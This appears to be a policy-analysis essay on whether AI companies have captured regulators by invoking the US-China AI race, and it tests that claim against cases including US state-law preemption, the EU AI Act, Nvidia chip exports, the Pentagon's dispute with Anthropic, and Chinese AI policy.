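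The 15 interviews that raised agenda-setting may not all have blamed the rivalry with China, because agenda-setting also includes talk about innovation, voluntary standards and the choice of which risks to measure. The study cites one interview, with grantmakers at a foundation, and a press report for its claim that companies regularly tell officials about an arms race. The researchers found the experts through referrals and lists rather than random sampling. The study is good evidence of how influence might work, but not of how often it succeeds.

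To classify influence in the news, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, such as lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerating what a technology can do. They then read 100 articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. They also found at least one justification in 49 of the articles.

The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. "National Interest", which covers warnings about falling behind or losing the AI race, ranked third. The fourth justification, competitiveness, appeared in 12, so National Interest appeared in 12 to 15. National Interest includes threats to any country or bloc, so some of these articles may be about Europe's fear of falling behind the United States.

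Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the count does not measure how much capture there is or what causes it. Researchers had collected 25 of the 100 articles because those articles dealt with industry influence. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those but in only 3 per cent of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters stories around three AI summits. Two people read each article independently, and in 35 cases they identified no mechanism in common, though they later discussed their differences and agreed on a final list.

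The classification also assumes part of what it needs to prove. One of its 27 mechanisms is a government "adopting industry framing", which includes officials who repeat an industry's position while dismissing others. An official who reached that position independently could look the same in a news story. A count of news reports can't support the paper's call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

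In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found three ideas that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. She calls the third "AI nationalism".

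At one hearing, the head of DeepMedia urged senators not to copy China's state-driven approach to regulation. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked them to weigh the risks of AI against keeping the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the Communist Party's values and asked how the United States could promote AI that supports open markets and democracy.

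Leach suggests that senators took up these ideas after the industry set them out, but Coons spoke at the first hearing, while her list of witnesses places Dally at the third and the head of DeepMedia at the fifth. Coons may have heard similar arguments elsewhere, or he may have formed his view of China independently of AI companies. Leach also does not count how often each idea came up, and she gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place but writes elsewhere that "ten of sixteen" came from the industry. The hearings do show that senators and companies often spoke about AI in the same way.

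### Why agreement does not prove capture

Officials may agree with companies because the evidence is good, or because they already opposed regulation. Officials and companies may also have reacted to the same event, such as DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

The government can also influence the companies. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, Meta offered its models for national security that November, and Google ended its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. The AI Now Institute expects the Trump administration to want companies to serve the state's interests more closely in return for government support. If a company talks about China because officials want to hear it, that is weak evidence that the company has changed the officials' minds.

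An agency's agreement with industry is weak evidence of capture, mainly because an independent agency would often agree too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the industry has captured an agency. A captured agency would support light rules 90 per cent of the time, and an independent agency that fears China or dislikes regulation would support them 80 per cent of the time. If the agency supports light rules, the observer's estimate should rise only to 53 per cent.

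Suppose an agency ignores its own experts and copies an exemption from a company's draft. If a captured agency would do this 30 per cent of the time and an independent one 5 per cent, an observer who had put the probability of capture at 50 per cent should raise it to 86 per cent. The observer would still have to show that the exemption harmed the public.

People disagree about what the public interest is. The experts in Wei's study named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares most about safety may see a decision as regulatory capture, while someone who cares most about innovation or national strength thinks it is right.

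## Five cases that test the claim of capture

People who disagree about the public interest can still check whether an industry got what it asked for and whether fear of a foreign rival helped. In some recent disputes companies cited the rivalry and lost, and in others the government cited it against the companies.

### The fight over American state laws

A company that sells AI across the United States would rather follow one federal rule than 50 different state rules, and might prefer to follow none. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, had held a hearing earlier that month called "Winning the AI Race".

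The industry was divided, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to preserve a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years, but she soon withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

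Supporters failed again that autumn to attach an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. He said that to win a race with adversaries for supremacy, American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for frontier developers, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

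In 2026 members of Congress from both parties tried to trade an override of state laws for federal rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on 4 June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the bill's duty to disclose catastrophic risks, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Senate negotiators went further in September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

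| Proposal | Effect on state laws | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | No laws aimed at model development for three years | Disclosure of catastrophic risks, and audits twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law would override state AI laws | A duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models |

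Supporters thus had to offer much more for an override after 16 months. If the rivalry argument had been winning over Congress, they would have had to offer less each time.

Neither draft got far. House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said a committee could not take up a bill until after the November elections.

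Democrats then won both houses of Congress, which upset Republican plans to override state laws (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). The state laws therefore remain in force. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects strong federal legislation to become much more likely when the new Congress meets in January 2027. But Trump can veto it (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

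### What the industry's political money bought

AI investors and executives also tried to influence congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The fund's leaders said laws like his would help China win the race for AI.

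They did not expect that argument to persuade voters. Their advertisements in the Democratic primary attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. The campaign against him failed. Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules, so AI money went to both sides.

The November results were no better for the industry's side. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who wrote that pro-AI funds and Elon Musk got almost nothing for their money. Voters in at least 38 places approved bans or limits on data centres, even though AI companies say they need to build many more to stay ahead of China.

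The elections were not a national vote on AI. Newton thinks discontent with the administration's support for the industry was one important reason for the result, along with prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. Hashim believes AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The money may have been too little to matter in a year when Republicans were losing everywhere.

The industry would almost certainly have sought an override of state AI laws even without a Chinese rival, because complying with many different laws costs money. Trump also had other reasons to oppose AI regulation. The rivalry mainly gave Republicans, who usually defend states' rights, a respectable reason to make an exception. That reason was enough for the president and the House in 2025, but not for the Senate.

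### France, Germany and Italy defend their own developers

European governments talk more about depending too much on American technology than about reaching superintelligence before China. By November 2023 the European Union had nearly finished negotiating its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. France, Germany and Italy then proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

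France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Mistral argued for lighter rules on the grounds that heavy obligations would crush young European companies and leave the market to American ones. One of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. As is common in cases of capture, he knew the officials negotiating the law and had a financial stake in the outcome.

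The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The compromise of December 2023 required all developers of general-purpose models to publish information about their training data and follow copyright law. It added safety duties for the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. The compromise exempted smaller open-weight models from some of the paperwork, which helped Mistral. A few days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was going to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent.

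In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt deceived, because Mistral had asked for lighter rules in the name of European independence. The investment was small and doesn't show that Microsoft was behind the lobbying, but the case shows that a government that weakens a rule for a national champion cannot be sure the champion will stay independent.

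Pressure on the Act grew after it became law. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed a "simplification" package, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

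These delays affect frontier AI much less than the word "simplification" suggests. The duties for developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from a year later. Mistral had by then signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Some of the delay also had an ordinary cause. The bodies that write the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and companies could not easily follow rules whose details did not exist.

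The European case also involves a foreign rival that itself asked for weaker rules. US Vice President J. D. Vance warned European leaders against excessive regulation at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. On the same day, the Commission published a work programme that withdrew a planned law on liability for harm from AI. The Commission must have drafted the programme before Vance spoke, so the speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, though earlier American pressure might have contributed.

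France would probably have defended Mistral even without a race between states, because French governments have protected national companies for generations. The wish to catch up with American companies is also hard to separate from ordinary commercial competition. But the American lead in AI, and the fear of relying on the United States, made it easier for Mistral to present its commercial interest as Europe's.

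### Selling chips to win, or refusing to sell them

Nvidia and its opponents in the debate over chip exports agree that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. Jensen Huang argues that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips will depend on American technology, while a ban would leave the market to the Chinese company Huawei and give it revenue to improve its own chips. Amodei opposes the sales because Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and, he thinks, every advanced chip sold to them helps them catch up. In January 2026 he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

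Both men have a commercial interest in their position. Nvidia wants customers, and Anthropic would like its Chinese competitors to have fewer chips.

Much of the disagreement is about time, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Huawei can make 300,000 advanced chips this year and raises its output by 50 per cent a year if it has the Chinese market to itself. If Nvidia sells China 500,000 chips a year, Huawei has fewer customers and its output grows by only 20 per cent a year.

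| Year | China's supply without Nvidia | China's supply with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| 2 | 450,000 | 860,000 |
| 3 | 675,000 | 932,000 |
| 4 | 1,012,500 | 1,018,400 |
| 5 | 1,518,750 | 1,122,080 |

Someone who thinks the next two or three years will decide the race should refuse to sell chips to China, while someone who expects it to last decades might sell them, provided the sales slow Huawei down. That is doubtful, because Beijing supports its chip makers whether or not Nvidia is in the market. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules.

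American policy has moved back and forth. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences to export the H20, which in effect stopped the sales. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia said the government would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. In December Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25 per cent.

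Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, officials consider applications to export the H200 to China case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and the buyer must show that it will keep them from military users. Chinese customers may receive no more than half as many H200s as American customers. The newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. The defence bill that was before Congress in early December would write an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales into law, so that officials could not lift it after talking to Nvidia.

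The 2025 policy changes look more like capture than anything in the fight over state laws. Nvidia had a clear interest, its chief executive spoke directly to the president, and policy soon moved in the company's direction. But the administration was also negotiating with Beijing over rare earths, metals that American factories need, and the commerce secretary linked the H20 decision to those talks. The government also had its own reason to approve sales, since it would get a share of the revenue. It is unclear whether the decision harmed the public, because that depends on who is right about Huawei.

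Rivalry caused the export controls that Nvidia fought, and lobbying and trade bargaining then loosened them. The same belief in a race supports both restricting and selling the chips, so an official who says that America must win could favor either policy.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The American government can also use its power against an AI company that refuses a request. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), issued a strategy memorandum on military AI (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told the armed forces to treat slowness as a greater danger than AI that does not fully do what its designers intend. He also gave officials 180 days to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

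Anthropic could not accept that clause. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and it had agreed to drop most of its restrictions for them. It kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without human control). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

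The company gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. On surveillance, it argued that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do. For instance, the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers. Until recently nobody had enough staff to combine such records into a profile of every citizen, but an AI system could. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not prevent such profiling.

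On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to guard against foreign saboteurs. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, and make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The court noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

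Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A few days later Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The day after that decision, one of his under-secretaries wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

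### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because Hegseth had relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law | A broader procurement security law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good motives |
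| Whether the government punished speech | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court set aside the label and the wider bans | The exclusion from Pentagon systems stands |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. Their only written justification was a four-page memorandum dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans. The officials also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Months after the bans, the government was still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

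The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, but held that a company's intentions don't matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions, so the company could in theory make a future model refuse a military task. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

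Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

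The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic control. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations, because voters can remove a president but not a company's managers. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it does not justify forbidding a maker of aircraft parts to use Claude for its payroll. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

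Much of the industry supported Anthropic. Clearinghouse's record of the case lists briefs from several technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google. OpenAI gained a customer from the dispute, but its staff could see that the same power might threaten their company.

Rivalry between states explains part of what Hegseth did. His strategy treats any limit on military AI as a danger in a race, and Chinese forces might well use autonomous weapons. But banning the surveillance of Americans would not slow the United States down against China, and trying to cut Anthropic off from every contractor did nothing to speed up the military. Generals disliked suppliers' conditions before the AI race began, so the demand for unlimited use might have come without it. The severity of the punishment was due more to domestic politics and resentment at being defied than to rivalry with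 China.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was looking for possible violations of that law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

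The FTC did not need a new AI law for this because it can already act against any company that treats consumers unfairly or deceives them. For example, if a developer tells customers that its model is safe when its own tests show otherwise, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive.

An agency under the industry's control would be unlikely to start such an inquiry. The inquiry might still serve a political purpose, because the president now has considerable control over the FTC and had recently tried to drive Anthropic out of government work. The subpoena to OpenAI, which is on better terms with the administration, counts against that explanation. The FTC had also opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, under President Biden. Rivalry with other states is therefore not needed to explain the FTC's interest in AI companies, and it has evidently not been enough to protect them from investigation.

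### Proposals to nationalise the laboratories

Some people expect the government to take over the laboratories altogether. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a project to build AGI, because he could not imagine it leaving such a weapon to start-ups. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a step in that direction, although Anthropic would have stayed in private hands.

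Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the government was more likely to gain control piece by piece, through security requirements, contracts, and oversight of what companies build and sell. The secret reviews of new models and the requested pause in cryptography research fit that prediction well. An outright seizure would face legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the takeover.

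Nationalisation would end the laboratories' private profit motive and most of their lobbying, but it would make the government both the developer of frontier AI and the judge of its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, and it withheld unwelcome safety findings. Officials who believed they were in a race would have the same reason to hurry as a company, and more power to keep their mistakes secret.

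### China's lenient rules and powerful party

Chinese AI companies also want light rules and have often had them. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has called China's approach strategically lenient. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the state wants the industry to grow and helps it as an investor, a customer and a provider of data, so its regulators have little wish to be strict. The softening of the generative AI rules in 2023 fits her account. Beijing has also moved away from plans for a comprehensive AI law and preferred narrower measures, such as a rule, in force since September 2025, that requires companies to label AI-generated content.

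China's leniency toward AI developers has never extended to politics. Chatbots must still avoid answers that the Communist Party considers subversive, even if this makes their developers less competitive with American companies. If competition with the United States determined every decision, the Party would have relaxed this rule first, because it restricts every model offered to the public.

The Party can also discipline any company, however important. In November 2020 officials stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a finance company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators. The following April they fined Ant's sister company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion, after it sold shares in New York against their wishes. State bodies have since taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and other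 technology companies, which give them a say in how the subsidiaries are run.

Rivalry with the United States has given Chinese officials more reasons to interfere with AI companies. DeepSeek would probably have preferred to train its models on Nvidia's chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged it to use Huawei's instead, and that the failure of this training had delayed its next model. A government controlled by its AI companies would not have asked one of the best of them to do this. Beijing accepted the delay in the hope of needing fewer American chips later.

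"Capture" fits China's system badly. Carpenter and Moss's test requires a public interest that people can state and argue about, and a policy that moves away from it. In China the Party decides what the public interest is, and no free press, opposition or independent court can show that a policy departs from it. Companies do influence the rules, because they comment on drafts, help to write technical standards and know far more about their models than officials do. But the Party allows that influence and can end it suddenly, as it did with Ma.

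Capture may better describe what happens in Chinese cities and provinces. A city that has invested in an AI company and depends on its taxes has a reason to overlook the company's faults, as an American state might. The central government can overrule the city, but only if it learns what the city has overlooked.

China would probably have treated its AI companies leniently even without an American rival. It issued its 2023 rules when the economy was weak after the pandemic and a property collapse, and officials were trying to regain the confidence of technology companies after the earlier crackdown. Rivalry better explains why the state directs companies towards Chinese chips and keeps some of their founders in the country.

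### The five cases compared

The last column is a judgement about events that never happened, so it is the least certain.

| Case | What the industry wanted | How people invoked the rivalry | What happened | Likely result without the rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American state laws | Most developers wanted a federal override | State rules would help China win | Congress refused, and Trump's order left state laws in force | The same campaign, with a weaker argument |
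| EU AI Act | Light duties for European developers | Europe would depend on American technology | Developers got some relief in 2023, and later delays mostly concerned other uses of AI | Much the same, since governments protect national companies anyway |
| Chip exports to China | Nvidia wanted to sell, while Anthropic wanted a ban | Each side said its policy would keep America ahead | The United States allows H200 sales under conditions but not Blackwell sales | No controls, so nothing to lobby against |
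| Pentagon and Anthropic | A contract with two limits on use | Military AI is a race, so limits are a danger | One court set aside a label and the wider bans, another upheld a separate exclusion | A dispute over terms, probably with a similar political quarrel |
| China | Light rules and access to good chips | The country must become self-reliant | Rules are light except on politics, and officials steer companies to Chinese chips | Light rules for the sake of growth, but less pressure over chips |
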